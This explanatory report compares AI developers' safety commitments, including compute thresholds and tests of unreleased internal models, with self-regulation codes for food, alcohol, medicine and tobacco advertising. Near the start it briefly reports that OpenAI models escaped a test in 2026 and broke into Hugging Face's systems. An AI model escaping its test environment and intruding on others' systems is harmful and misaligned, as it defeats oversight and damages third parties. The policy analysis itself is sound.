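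Promises about public release can miss what a company does with a model beforehand. The 2023 commitments included testing before release, but this sets no deadline for testing a model that the company keeps for its own use. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, described three unreleased models, from August, September and November, that appeared in data Anthropic published in December 2026. The November model scored markedly higher on Anthropic's overall measure of capability than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

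An unreleased model can still cause harm outside the company. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models escaped from a test in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders are also unlikely to notice risky internal use. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs," and proposed figures that companies could publish about their internal work.

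Some texts cover more than release. The Seoul commitments cover development as well as deployment, and Anthropic's original pause pledge included training. California's *SB 53*, which became law in 2025, also deals with assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models. But a narrow definition in one part of a text can undo the wider scope of another. State officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it.

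Safety frameworks also depend on how a company defines danger. A typical threshold is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use weapons of mass destruction, according to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Someone then has to decide how much help is too much, what counts as a basic background and which safeguards are sufficient.

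Test results can inform these decisions, but developers still have to interpret them. The same report describes a test that compares how well novices with and without access to the model complete a simulated version of the steps in a biological attack. Suppose 10 percent succeed without the model and 16 percent succeed with it. One developer could call this a 60 percent increase and treat the model as dangerous, while another could note that most novices still failed and release it. Both could say they had followed their frameworks. A numerical threshold set before the test would leave less room for interpretation, although the developer would still choose the number and design the test.

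Judgment matters more as models improve. Developers have justified releases partly by arguing that test results put an upper limit on what a model can do. For example, a model that fails a simple laboratory task probably can't guide someone through a harder one. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that the available tests are becoming too easy to provide such limits. Once a model passes every test, its developer needs other evidence to argue that it remains below a danger threshold.

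### The 10^26 threshold

The closest AI parallel to an audience threshold is the threshold of 10^26 training operations used in several American laws and proposals. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the American use of high computing thresholds to an executive order by President Joe Biden. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold one-tenth as high to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks.

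Computing power is useful for setting a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, much as a broadcaster can estimate an audience before a program airs. But both measures are indirect. The number of operations measures the computing used to train a model, and a developer with better methods can get more ability from the same amount. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations one year would take 10^26 the next and about 3 × 10^25 the year after. A threshold of 10^26 would then no longer cover new models with that ability, even though they were no less dangerous.

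This may already be happening. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The statement appears in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), alongside data on how the company's models had improved since 2023.

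Whether those models fall outside a law depends on which computing operations the law counts. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further to solve problems and follow instructions, using methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. California's SB 53 counts the operations from the original training and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate computing and cost test for fine-tuned models.

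Anthropic's figure seems to include the later stages too. A LessWrong user reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, had clarified this. This removes the most obvious mismatch with California's count, but another is possible. 机器之心 described the figure as the computing used in a single training run, and companies sometimes build a new model by continuing to train an old one. If the old model took 7 × 10^25 operations and the new run adds 5 × 10^25, each run is below the threshold, but California's method gives a total of 1.2 × 10^26, which is above it.

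If Anthropic used California's counting method, most of its 2026 models fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model. The company is probably still covered by the law, since "most" suggests that at least one model exceeded the threshold. But the duties attached to each new frontier model, such as publishing a report at release, would not apply to the models below it. Outsiders cannot easily tell which models are exempt from these duties, and a commenter on the LessWrong post could only guess from estimates of the models' size and cost.

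OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit could apply to unreleased models, and it would reflect improvements in pretraining methods that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The limit would therefore treat two models with the same loss alike, even though they could differ greatly in what they can do.

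## Who checks food companies and why the figures differ

Food companies that sign advertising pledges usually report keeping them. Published compliance rates for television are nearly always above 90 percent and sometimes reach 100. Independent researchers in several of the same countries found that most food commercials on the channels they studied were still for unhealthy products. Both results can be right, because the companies and the researchers mostly measured different things.

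### How the programs check compliance

The staff of the American initiative (CFBAI) do the checking themselves, and two of them, Range and Fentonmiller (2025), describe the procedure in *Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative Annual Report 2024*. Each of the 21 participating companies files a yearly report on the products it advertised to children and the media it used. The staff also monitor commercials on children's channels through an ad-tracking service and buy audience data from Nielsen, which measures what a representative panel of households watches. In 2024 they visited more than 1,000 websites, games, apps and YouTube channels.

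A television commercial passes if the food meets the initiative's nutrition criteria or if children under 13 make up less than 30 percent of the audience (25 percent for four companies). For 2024 the staff reported a compliance rate of 99.4 percent, with individual companies between 98.8 and 100 percent. The staff's test was stricter than the pledge in one respect, because it counted a failure whenever the measured audience was over the threshold, while a company keeps its pledge if it expected few children when it bought the airtime. Online, the staff found only one problem that required a company to act. An error on the gaming platform Roblox briefly showed a candy advertisement to children, and the company that owns the candy reported it.

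The EU Pledge hires contractors instead. The monitoring report by the EU Pledge (2009) sets out how the consulting firm Accenture carried out the first check:

1. Accenture collected records of the commercials that the eleven member companies had aired in six countries from January to March 2009, 414,553 in all.
2. It picked out those for products that failed the company's own nutrition criteria. If a company had promised not to advertise anything to children, Accenture kept all its commercials.
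3. It looked up the audience at the time each of these commercials aired, and counted a breach if most viewers were under 12.

Accenture found 480 breaches, about 0.1 percent of the total. It suspected that 298 were statistical errors, because they aired at night to tiny audiences, but it counted them anyway. A second firm, PricewaterhouseCoopers, used questionnaires to check the promise not to advertise in primary schools. About 100 schools in each of four countries replied, and the firm reported 93 percent compliance. The pledge's members also asked a former director of the French advertising self-regulator to review the work, and he vouched for it.

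The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), which runs the pledge, now uses the media consultancy Ebiquity for television and the European Advertising Standards Alliance (EASA) for digital media. Reliable audience figures are often unavailable for digital media, so reviewers have to judge whether a page appeals mainly to children. EASA's *2019 Monitoring Report EU Food Pledge Survey* (2022) covers features such as animation, sound effects and toys offered as prizes. For 2024, WFA (2025) reported that 14 of 115 influencer posts failed, only two of them because they appealed mainly to children under 13. The other twelve were possible breaches of general advertising codes.

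The International Food and Beverage Alliance (IFBA) also pays contractors, and its *Compliance reporting* lists results for its worldwide pledge and several national ones. The table combines IFBA's television figures with those above and an earlier result from WFA (2016).

| Pledge and year | Checker | Television sample | Reported compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Pledge, 2009 | Accenture | 414,553 commercials | 99.8% |
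| IFBA worldwide, 2015 | Accenture | 718,451 commercials | 97% |
| Australian initiatives, 2016 | External auditor | More than 145,000 hours | 99.25% |
| Gulf States, 2019 | Ipsos | 413,481 commercials | 100% |
| Switzerland, 2020 | Media Focus | 13,986 commercials | 99.2% |
| IFBA worldwide, 2022 | Ebiquity | 1,888,129 commercials | 91.3% |
| EU Pledge, 2024 | Ebiquity | Six countries, January to March | 98.7% |
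| CFBAI, 2024 | The program's own staff | Nielsen data, April to September | 99.4% |

The lowest figure, 91.3 percent, comes from the first three months of a revised IFBA policy. Companies may have needed time to adjust, but Ebiquity also checked a different set of countries each year, so the cause is uncertain. A compliance rate can fall when the terms become stricter, even if companies are not behaving worse.

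### What the percentages count

These rates depend heavily on which commercials the checker includes in the total. Accenture in 2009 and the CFBAI staff in 2024 both divided the number of breaches by all the signatories' commercials, at any hour and for any audience. A chocolate commercial during the late news therefore counted as compliant, even though the pledge did not restrict it.

Suppose a company airs 100,000 commercials a year, of which 1,000 appear in children's programs, and half of those 1,000 are for restricted products. Its compliance rate is 99.5 percent if the checker counts all its commercials and 50 percent if the checker counts only those in children's programs. Both calculations are correct, but the second is a much better measure of whether the company keeps its promise where it applies. The significance of the 480 breaches in 2009 also depends on the total number of commercials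 in children's programs. They would be 0.48 percent of 100,000 commercials but 48 percent of 1,000.

Another figure on IFBA's list has the same weakness. In October 2021, Nielsen studied online advertising in twelve countries for the alliance and concluded that only 1.45 percent of the ads served to children under 12 were for products high in fat, sugar or salt. That is a share of all ads, including those for non-food products such as toys and games. If 3 percent of all the ads were for food, nearly half the food ads would have been for unhealthy products.

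In WFA's 2024 results, 98.7 percent of member companies' television commercials complied with the pledge, yet about 84 percent of those that children under 13 saw were for foods the companies had promised not to advertise to them. Ebiquity, which checked compliance, also measured how often children saw the commercials. The average was 1.05 a day, of which 0.88 were for products that failed the pledge's nutrition criteria. Compliance could still be high because children saw most of these commercials during programs with mainly older audiences, which the pledge does not cover. WFA described this exposure as relatively low. Over a full year, 0.88 a day would come to about 320 commercials per child.

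### What independent researchers found

In *The impact of initiatives to limit the advertising of food and beverage products*, Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein (2013) systematically reviewed studies of children's exposure to advertising for less healthy foods after companies or governments had introduced restrictions. Peer-reviewed studies from several countries found that high levels of such advertising continued, while industry-sponsored reports found very high adherence to the voluntary codes. The reviewers noted that different programs used different criteria, which made independent assessment difficult. They concluded that companies could adhere to the codes without sufficiently reducing the advertising children see.

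Germany, for example, was one of the six countries in the 2009 check that produced the 99.8 percent rate. *Do television food commercials target children in Germany* found that a year later, 98.2 percent of food commercials on three channels were for "non-core" foods, roughly those that a healthy diet does not require, and concluded that the EU Pledge had failed in its purpose. But that figure included commercials by companies that had never signed and commercials during programs that the pledge did not cover, so it cannot show that any signatory broke the pledge.

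Stefanie Landwehr and Monika Hartmann applied two standards to the same commercials. According to the University of Bonn, they recorded 88 hours of German advertising in October 2011 and October 2014, including 3,047 commercials for food and drink. They classified 697 of these as aimed at children, based on tone and content, and separated signatories from other companies. By 2014 almost all the commercials on children's television met the pledge's nutrition criteria. The results were less favorable under the stricter criteria behind Britain's statutory rules. Signatories also ran child-friendly commercials for unhealthy products during adult programs, which many children watch too. The same recordings thus confirmed both the industry's high compliance and the critics' main complaint.

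Differences in definition do not explain every gap. Roberts, Pettigrew and colleagues (2012), in *Compliance with children’s television food advertising regulations in Australia*, found breaches that companies had left out of their reports or understated. They bought advertising data from a media monitoring company, covering the four main free channels in Australia's five largest cities in September and October 2010. They then checked the food commercials shown during official children's viewing periods against the law and the industry's two voluntary initiatives.

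They found 426 food commercials in these periods and 951 breaches, 619 of the law and 332 of the voluntary rules. Breaches outnumbered commercials because the rules overlapped and one commercial could break several. A single fish finger campaign featuring an animated pirate aired 139 times and broke two of the food manufacturers' rules each time, accounting for 278 of the 332 voluntary breaches. The total therefore reflects repetition more than the number of companies that broke their promises.

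In its own report, Simplot, the fish-finger manufacturer, had acknowledged "occasions" when its commercial aired in children's periods by accident. Ferrero, Coca-Cola and Kraft had reported no advertising to children under 12, but Roberts and colleagues found eight commercials for Ferrero products and one each for the other two. Ten commercials in two months could easily be scheduling mistakes, but the industry's compliance report did not include them, and the fast-food initiative had not published a report.

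Many of the other commercials came from companies outside the voluntary initiatives. Only two of the five heaviest advertisers in children's periods, Simplot and McDonald's, had signed one. Almost 83 percent of the foods advertised were what Australia's dietary guide calls "extras", foods people do not need for a healthy diet.

### A ceiling on what a pledge can do

A short calculation connects a compliance rate with the amount of unhealthy food advertising that children see:

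**Largest possible reduction = signatories' market share × share of exposure covered × share of products restricted × compliance rate**

Market share here means the signatories' share of the unhealthy food advertising that children see, not their share of food sales. Each later term applies to what remains after the previous one.

Suppose children in an invented country see 1,000 commercials each for unhealthy food in a year. Signatories pay for 70 percent of them, or 700. Of those, 40 percent, or 280, appear in programs the pledge covers. Half of these, 140, are for products that fail the companies' nutrition criteria, while the other half pass the companies' criteria despite being unhealthy by an independent standard. If the companies comply 98 percent of the time, they withdraw about 137 commercials:

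0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.98 ≈ 0.14

Exposure therefore falls by at most about 14 percent. If the companies move half of the withdrawn commercials to programs outside the pledge, and children see them there, exposure falls by about 7 percent. An inspector would report 98 percent compliance in both cases.

Raising compliance in this country from 98 to 100 percent would remove only three more commercials per child. Doubling the share of exposure covered, from 40 to 80 percent, would remove another 137.

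The compliance rate in the formula must cover only the commercials the pledge restricts. CFBAI's 99.4 percent is calculated over all of a company's advertising, so it cannot be used directly. If signatories withdrew only half of the 140 restricted commercials, exposure would fall by 7 percent before any displacement, but the rate over all their advertising could still be close to 100 percent.

The ceiling also applies only to what the pledge requires, and companies can do more. Range and Fentonmiller report that 16 of CFBAI's 21 participants directed no food advertising to children in 2024, although the pledge allows ads for foods that meet its criteria. SuperAwesome, a publisher of children's digital content, applies CFBAI's nutrition criteria to all food advertisers, including non-signatories. Exposure can therefore fall further under a pledge than its terms require. Studies of exposure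 over time are needed to tell whether the pledge caused the fall.

The first term of the formula, the share of advertising that participants account for, has shrunk on children's television. CFBAI participants accounted for 71 percent of the food advertising in the program's own survey of children's channels in 2022, 57 percent in 2023 and 30 percent in 2024. Part of the 2024 drop occurred because the cereal company WK Kellogg was no longer a participant, but the share would have been only 40 percent with its brands included. As participants leave these channels, stricter terms or better checks can affect a smaller share of the food advertising that remains.

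### Who pays the checker

The companies that sign the EU and IFBA pledges hire the firms that check their compliance. A contractor may worry about losing the next contract if its report is unfavorable. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state regulator in Gujarat, India, and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

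Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its pollution. On paper, the regulator could bar a dishonest auditor and close a plant that broke its limits. But plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggested that some auditors were not taking them.

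Duflo and colleagues included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned half of those in each region to a new system. They made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These repeat visits were known as back-checks.
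- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers back-checked a sample of them near the end of the experiment for comparison. Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system reduced the probability of a false pass by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully for plants in the new one, so the improvement probably did not come from hiring more honest people.

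The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings normally vary. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. They presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but cautioned that the results might not apply to other industries or countries.

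The experiment is relevant to pledges because it shows that a checker's incentives can badly distort its findings and that better incentives can correct much of the distortion. It gives no reason to conclude that Accenture or Ebiquity misreported anything. They worked with records of public broadcasts, and a critic could buy similar data and repeat the count. In Gujarat, by contrast, usually nobody could contradict the auditor before the back-checks. The Australian study served as a kind of back-check on the food industry and found errors.

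Changing who pays the auditor would also leave in place the main weakness of the food checks, which is that the companies wrote the terms. Even an honest auditor with a guaranteed fee could only have applied those terms, and the certifiers of Responsible Care were limited in the same way. Independent payment would help more if whoever paid the auditor could also decide what to measure. Even then, accurate reports might not change companies' behavior. The Gujarat regulator could fine or close a plant, but a pledge program can usually only expel a member or refer it to the authorities.

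### Why outsiders could check at all

Independent research on food pledges was possible because television advertising is public. Landwehr and Hartmann needed only recordings and a consistent way to classify them. Roberts and colleagues could buy a dataset of every commercial with its time, channel and cost, and audience researchers such as Nielsen sell estimates of who was watching. Most companies also published their pledges and nutrition criteria, so outsiders could apply the companies' own tests. None of this required the companies' cooperation, whereas checking an AI developer's safety tests usually would.

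One missing piece of information can still make checking very difficult. Australia's legal restrictions applied during periods that each broadcaster chose within limits the regulator set. Broadcasters gave the regulator their schedules every year, but the public could not readily see them, even though the country's complaints system relied on the public to notice breaches. Earlier researchers had therefore guessed the periods, based on when many children were likely to be watching. Roberts and colleagues got the schedules only after the regulator had obtained written permission from each broadcaster, and the regulator's staff knew of no earlier release.

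Digital advertising is harder to observe because two children using the same site can see different ads. Range and Fentonmiller acknowledge that no single reliable source covers children's online content or its audiences, so CFBAI's staff check a sample. They cite a 2025 study of children aged three to eight, by Frances Fleming-Milici and colleagues, which found no food ads on YouTube Kids. On the main YouTube site, children who saw any food ads saw only one on average. FoodNavigator's *Food companies further limit advertising to children across digital media* (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, but reports that two-thirds of children saw branded content for candy, fast food and other unhealthy products on YouTube. Both findings can be true if most of the branded content appeared in the videos themselves rather than in ads.

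A similar gap appears in Saudi Arabia. Ipsos's 2019 finding of full compliance in the Gulf also covered 162 websites. But Al-Jawaldeh and Jabbour report that the Saudi food regulator found frequent promotion of unhealthy foods on the YouTube channels that children in the country watched most between 2016 and 2021. The promotions included discount codes and scenes in which characters ate the products before a contest. Al-Jawaldeh and Jabbour do not say which companies were behind them, so some or all may have come from non-signatories.

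## Complaints and penalties in alcohol, medicine and tobacco codes

The food pledges rely on staff or contractors to look for breaches, while codes for alcohol and medicines rely more on complaints. When someone complains about an advertisement to the body that runs the code, a panel checks whether the advertisement breaks it. If the panel finds a breach, the company withdraws the advertisement and, in some systems, pays a charge.

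### A complaint about a bladder drug

In 2011 the drug company Astellas sent Swedish doctors a letter headed "Important information for people who work in health care". Companies may use the label "Important information" only for news such as a newly discovered side effect or the withdrawal of a drug. The letter instead promoted Vesicare, an Astellas drug for an overactive bladder.

According to Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015), in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, Sweden's medicines regulator complained about the letter but did not rule on it, because it has handed most of the policing of drug advertising to the industry's trade association. The complaint went to a committee of twelve: a chairperson with legal training, six industry representatives, three members for the general public and two medical experts. The association appoints all twelve, although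 it consults outside bodies about the public and medical members.

The regulator alleged that the letter was disguised promotion. The committee rejected this but found that Astellas had broken the rules on information. It classed the breach as serious, which meant a charge of at least 100,000 kronor, or about €11,200. The regulator normally accepts the committee's decisions even when it disagrees.

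Most other Swedish complaints go first to an examiner, a physician whom the association appoints. The losing company can appeal to the committee. A company must try to settle the matter privately before complaining about a rival, and it pays the charge itself if the examiner finds no breach. Doctors and members of the public can complain directly and for free.

### Who reports drug companies

Zetterqvist and colleagues collected all the complaints that the Swedish body and its British counterpart handled from 2004 to 2012. The two bodies found breaches in 536 Swedish cases and 597 British ones, more than one a week in each country. Misleading claims were the most common breach. The bodies treated nearly a fifth of the cases as particularly serious.

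The two countries learned of possible breaches in very different ways:

| Source of complaint | UK (933 complaints) | Sweden (916 complaints) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug companies | 26% | 28% |
| Health professionals | 40% | 7% |
| Government medicines regulator | 0.8% | 11% |
| The code body's own monitoring | 0.2% | 47% |

Both bodies were supposed to monitor advertising as well as respond to complaints. Swedish companies had to send the examiner copies of their printed promotions, mailings, films and internet advertisements. British companies had to do so only on request, and the British body's monitoring led to two cases in nine years. In Sweden, monitoring led to 44 of the 101 serious cases. Some of those might have been found anyway, but a body that relied only on complaints would probably have missed many.

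The British system was better at finding misconduct that leaves no printed record. Many of its serious cases concerned sales representatives' behavior or gifts and hospitality for doctors, while none of the serious Swedish cases did. One possible reason is that the British body normally keeps the names of individual complainants confidential. It received 45 complaints from current or former industry employees, and the Swedish body received none.

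A falling number of breaches can be misleading in either system. Swedish rulings against companies fell by 23 percent between 2004 and 2012, but companies submitted 41 percent fewer promotional items, so rulings per submitted item rose by about 30 percent.

The charges were small. In the most recent years studied, they averaged €447,000 a year across the whole Swedish industry and €765,000 across the British one. That is about €140 for every €1 million of drug sales in Sweden and €51 in the UK. Over the full nine years, the British charges came to roughly €10,600 for each case in breach. The charges were meant to pay for running the system, but in the UK they did not cover those costs.

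The British body described publicity as its main sanction. It advertised the most serious breaches in the professional press, and the trade association temporarily suspended a company's membership three times. The Swedish body could order a company to publish a correction but never did.

Some companies broke the codes repeatedly. Seven had more than ten serious rulings against them across the two countries, and Pfizer had the most, with 19. Large companies have more chances to break the rules because they run more campaigns, but this does not explain why a company would repeat a claim after losing a case. Bayer kept advertising its erectile dysfunction drug Levitra as fast-acting after three successive rulings on that claim, which contradicted the approved product information.

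### The adult-audience standard for alcohol

American alcohol companies follow codes run by three trade associations, one each for beer, wine and spirits. The codes set the minimum share of an advertisement's audience that must be 21, the legal drinking age, or older. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has repeatedly reviewed whether companies meet this minimum. Unlike academic researchers, the FTC can order companies to hand over their records.

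In its first review, the FTC (1999) urged the industry to raise the threshold, which then allowed up to half the audience to be under 21, and to let third parties review compliance. The FTC's *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry* (2014) gives the results of all four reviews:

| FTC review | Minimum adult share | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 50% | Poor compliance |
| 2003 | 50% | 99% compliance |
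| 2008 | 70% | 92.5% of placements complied in early 2005 |
| 2014 | 70% | 93.1% of placements complied in early 2011 |

Compliance improved as companies began to meet a standard they had neglected, then adopted a stricter one and mostly kept to it. Many of the remaining failures were on local radio stations, whose small audiences are hard to predict.

In 2011 the associations raised the threshold again, to 71.6 percent, to match the share of Americans who were 21 or older in the latest census. A program whose audience has the same age mix as the country just meets this standard. Companies therefore have to avoid programs with unusually young audiences, but they can advertise during almost anything else. The FTC calculated that the new threshold would have forced them to move only about 1.7 percent of their early 2011 placements.

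Adults made up 85.4 percent of the total audience for the 14 companies' advertisements in that period, so under-21s made up about 15 percent, roughly half their share of the population. But like the food pledges' thresholds, this threshold does not limit how many advertisements young people see. If companies doubled their advertising in the same programs, young people would see twice as much of it and the compliance rate would stay the same.

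*Industry self-regulation of alcohol marketing* (Noel, Babor and Robaina, 2017) systematically reviewed 96 publications from many countries, 57 of them on exposure. It found that young people's exposure to alcohol advertising had risen over time, even as studies documented better compliance with the thresholds.

### Panels and researchers disagree about content

Most alcohol codes also forbid content that appeals mainly to minors or suggests that drinking brings social or sexual success. All 19 studies in Noel and colleagues' review that compared advertisements with a code found violations. Five reported violation rates of 100 percent, but they had deliberately chosen advertisements that seemed to break the rules. Studies that used random or complete samples are more informative, and they found rates of 12 to 86 percent for television and 0 to 52 percent for magazines.

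Such a wide range suggests that the results depend heavily on who applies the code. The 86 percent figure came from British television, but the British advertising industry's own regulator had reported 99.7 percent compliance for alcohol advertising across all media in 2009. The samples differed, but the reviewers probably also judged the ads differently. Most people can agree on whether 70 percent of an audience is over 21, but they may disagree about whether a commercial set at a lively party implies that beer makes people popular.

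Researchers have tested complaint panels by sending them advertisements that independent raters had already judged to be in breach. *Does industry self-regulation protect young people from exposure to alcohol marketing?* (Noel and Babor, 2016) reviews the results. Australian researchers submitted 16 such advertisements in 1986 and 1987, and the panel rejected all but one of the complaints. Another Australian team submitted 14 in 2004 and 2005, and the panel upheld none. In five European countries, panels upheld 24 percent of 199 complaints. The complaint panels upheld only 5 of 47 complaints that an advertisement appealed to young people, in cases where a panel of young people had agreed that it did.

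Noel and Babor blamed unreliable ways of judging advertisements and conflicts of interest, since the industry appoints and pays most of the panels. The raters may also have read the codes more strictly than the drafters intended. Some panels were much more receptive to complaints. In Denmark, for example, a public health network filed 59 complaints between 2000 and 2005, and 37 succeeded.

More recent reviews have not settled the matter. *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing*, from 2023, found consistent but very limited evidence that self-regulation of advertising content is ineffective. The 2025 review *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use* located two earlier reviews on the separate question of whether self-regulation changes how much people drink. One found no evidence either way,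 and the other drew a negative conclusion that its evidence did not support.

### The industry's case for policing itself

Supporters of self-regulation argue that companies are well placed to police one another. A drug manufacturer employs people who can spot a distorted clinical claim in a rival's brochure, and it loses sales if doctors believe the claim. Competitors filed about a quarter of the medicine complaints in both countries, and 56 percent of the complaints that the American spirits association, DISCUS, received about advertisements from 2004 to 2007.

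An industry body can also act quickly. A Swedish drug company must obey the examiner's ruling at once, even while it appeals. DISCUS has attributed the success of its code partly to its willingness to adapt to new technology, and in 2011 it issued guidance on digital marketing. Between 2009 and 2012 it also found ten violations by nonmember companies and persuaded 90 percent of those companies to respond appropriately. Self-regulation costs taxpayers little. According to Youth Today, saving government resources was one reason the FTC gave in 2008 for preferring it for alcohol marketing.

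Complaints from competitors have limits, however. A brewer has much more reason to report a rival that disparages its beer than one whose advertisement makes beer in general attractive to teenagers, especially if it runs similar advertisements itself. Companies may also use the system against competitors. Noel and Babor cite an analysis by the Marin Institute, an alcohol industry watchdog, which found that complaints to DISCUS from within the industry were 12.7 times more likely to succeed than others. Companies without a representative on the DISCUS board were three times more likely to lose. Companies may choose stronger cases than the public does, and board members may know the code better. But senior executives of member companies decide the cases, so favoritism is also plausible.

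Some bodies are also slow. The US Beer Institute sends a complaint to the brewer first, and its panel considers the matter only if the complainant is dissatisfied and asks again. Noel and Babor pointed out that the advertisement can keep running in the meantime and the campaign may be over before the panel decides. The Beer Institute also refuses complaints from competitors, a policy the FTC asked it to change in 2014. From 2006 to 2014, the Institute received 14 complaints from watchdog groups and individuals and upheld one, about an internet advertisement for Sparks, an alcoholic energy drink.

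### The cigarette code loses its enforcer

The American cigarette industry once set up much stronger enforcement. In 1964, a few months after the Surgeon General reported on the dangers of smoking, the nine major manufacturers announced a joint advertising code. Time called it a clear attempt to forestall, or at least soften, regulation by the FTC. The companies promised not to aim advertisements at young people or make fraudulent health claims. They appointed Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, to administer the code. He could veto advertisements before publication and fine companies up to $100,000.

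In *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States*, Richards, Tye and Fischer reviewed cigarette advertising over the following 32 years and concluded that companies had regularly violated the code's main provisions in both letter and spirit. The industry quietly dismantled the enforcement system soon after adopting the code and omitted it entirely from the 1990 revision. Throughout, it cited the code as evidence that it advertised responsibly and needed no further regulation.

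Industry standards were also supposed to keep tobacco billboards away from schools and playgrounds, but the Institute of Medicine's *Growing up Tobacco Free* (1994) reported billboards next to both. The companies Meyner policed could take away his powers without asking anyone outside the industry.

### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about profit will be deterred from breaking a code if the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

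**Chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the breach**

Under these codes, the chance of being caught depends on someone noticing the breach, complaining and winning, each of which can be unlikely. Noel and Babor cite a study by the European Forum for Responsible Drinking, an industry body, which identified 249 alcohol advertisements in 15 countries in 2006 that broke a self-regulatory code or French law. Only 50 of them drew a complaint, and panels upheld 15 complaints, or about one for every 17 advertisements in breach.

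Suppose a misleading claim would earn a drug company an extra €200,000 over a year, and the chance of being caught is 1 in 10. If the penalty is €10,000, close to the British average per case, the expected penalty is only €1,000. To deter the company, the penalty would have to exceed €2 million. Better detection alone would not be enough, because even if the company were certain to be caught, it would still gain €190,000 after paying the €10,000 penalty.

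Withdrawing the advertisement also costs the company money, but how much depends on when the ruling comes. If it comes after six months, the company has already earned €100,000, and doctors have prescribed on the basis of the claim. If an examiner caught every such advertisement within two weeks, the company would earn only about €7,700 before withdrawing it. Even the €10,000 penalty would then make the breach unprofitable.

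Bad publicity can add to the penalty if customers or investors react to it, but someone has to name the company first. American law prevented the FTC from publishing its alcohol placement data by company or brand, so FTC staff could only contact the companies with poor results privately.

Checking advertisements before they appear avoids much of the problem, because a company earns nothing from an advertisement that never runs. Canada has had a voluntary pre-screening system for alcohol advertisements since 1997. In 1998 its reviewers examined 5,200 advertisements, required changes to 44 percent and rejected another 12 percent, or about 2,900 in total. Companies may have submitted rough drafts, knowing that reviewers would correct them, so this figure probably overstates how many advertisements would otherwise have broken the rules. Complaints led to far fewer interventions. In 2004 Canadians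 filed 230 complaints about alcohol advertising, and 24 succeeded.

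## Whether food pledges changed what children see

To find out whether a food pledge changed what children see, researchers have to estimate how many advertisements would have reached children without it. Compliance reports and complaint rulings cannot provide this estimate. It is difficult to make because nobody has assigned pledges to companies or countries at random.

### Three ways to estimate an effect

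The simplest study design compares advertising before and after a pledge took effect. Its main weakness is that other things, such as how much television children watch, also change over the same years.

Researchers can also compare signatories with companies that did not sign. Both groups face the same economy and viewers, but they may have differed greatly before the pledge. A pledge on advertising to children attracts companies that sell to children. A cereal maker that signed may therefore still air more commercials for sugary food than a cooking oil company that did not, even if the pledge made the cereal maker cut back.

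Another study design compares places with different rules. But those places also differ in wealth, television channels and eating habits, and an industry may have adopted a pledge because its country already had a lot of advertising for unhealthy food.

A study's design can reverse its result. Lisa Powell and colleagues published three studies of the American initiative (CFBAI) between 2010 and 2013. Two compared the years before and after it began, and both found improvements. The other compared members with non-members and found that unhealthy products made up a larger share of members' food advertisements in children's programs than of non-members'. Boyland, McGale and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing*, use these three studies to explain why the research as a whole looks inconsistent.

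### What the reviews found

Boyland and colleagues carried out the broadest review of this evidence for the WHO. They searched for studies up to March 2020 and included 44, all observational and all but one from high-income countries. The studies measured advertising in too many ways for the reviewers to average the results, so they took one result per outcome from each study and counted how many pointed toward a public health benefit. This method gives small and large studies equal weight and doesn't measure the size of an effect.

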